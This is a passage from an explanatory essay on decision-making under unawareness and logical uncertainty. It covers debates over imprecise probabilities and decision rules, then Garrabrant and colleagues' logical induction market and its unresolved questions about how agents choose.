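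Critics object that unforeseen good and bad effects should cancel out on average, because we don't know which are larger. Defenders of the argument reply that not knowing the balance is different from knowing that it is zero. They add that each newly discovered effect should change our beliefs about the effects still to be discovered, so an exact balance would be a coincidence. Critics also point out that people choose sensibly in everyday life despite being unaware of many things. Defenders reply that everyday goals depend much less on what we have missed. For example, someone who plans a walk without thinking about litter can still have good reason to expect a pleasant walk.

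Unawareness alone is not enough for the argument, because an agent can give the catch-all a single probability and a single utility, and will then nearly always find one act better than another. To rule this out, the defenders must also show that any single number would be arbitrary, which is the older argument from false precision, and they need a decision rule such as maximality. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the same forum, separates these two steps and asks readers which one they reject. Someone who accepts imprecise beliefs but follows maxmin can still rank the acts, though perhaps too pessimistically.

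### Having the facts but not the answer

An agent can list every possibility and have all the relevant facts but still be unsure of a distant binary digit of π because it can't do the calculation. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires a probability of 1 for anything that follows logically from what the agent knows. An agent that assigns a probability of 1/2 to the digit being 1 is being sensible, but it violates this requirement.

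In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a way to assign such probabilities. It works like a market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. A separate process gradually proves theorems. The traders are computer programs, including every strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The prices are acceptable if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

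Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is 1" at $0.60 for each of many distant binary digits of π, although only half of them were 1. A trader could sell a share each time for $0.60 and pay out $0.50 on average, so its profits would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach $0.50, unless a fast program can predict the digits. If every statement in an easily generated series is provable, a trader could profit by buying the shares for less than $1, so their prices must approach $1, even if the proofs take far too long to find.

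Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. It simulates more and more traders and searches for prices at which their combined trades can't make a significant profit. Its probabilities become fully consistent only in the limit, and it is far too slow for practical use. It doesn't address unawareness, because it works in a fixed formal language that can express every statement from the start.

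The method also leaves open how an agent should use these probabilities to choose. If the agent is a program, its choice is itself a mathematical fact. Suppose it can prove that it will refuse a bet. In ordinary logic, "if it accepts, it wins" and "if it accepts, it loses" are then both true, because it never accepts. Traders can't make money by correcting a bad estimate of what accepting would bring, since nothing ever tests the estimate. The agent might therefore keep refusing a good bet, like the pessimist in the bandit problem who never tries the unfamiliar option.
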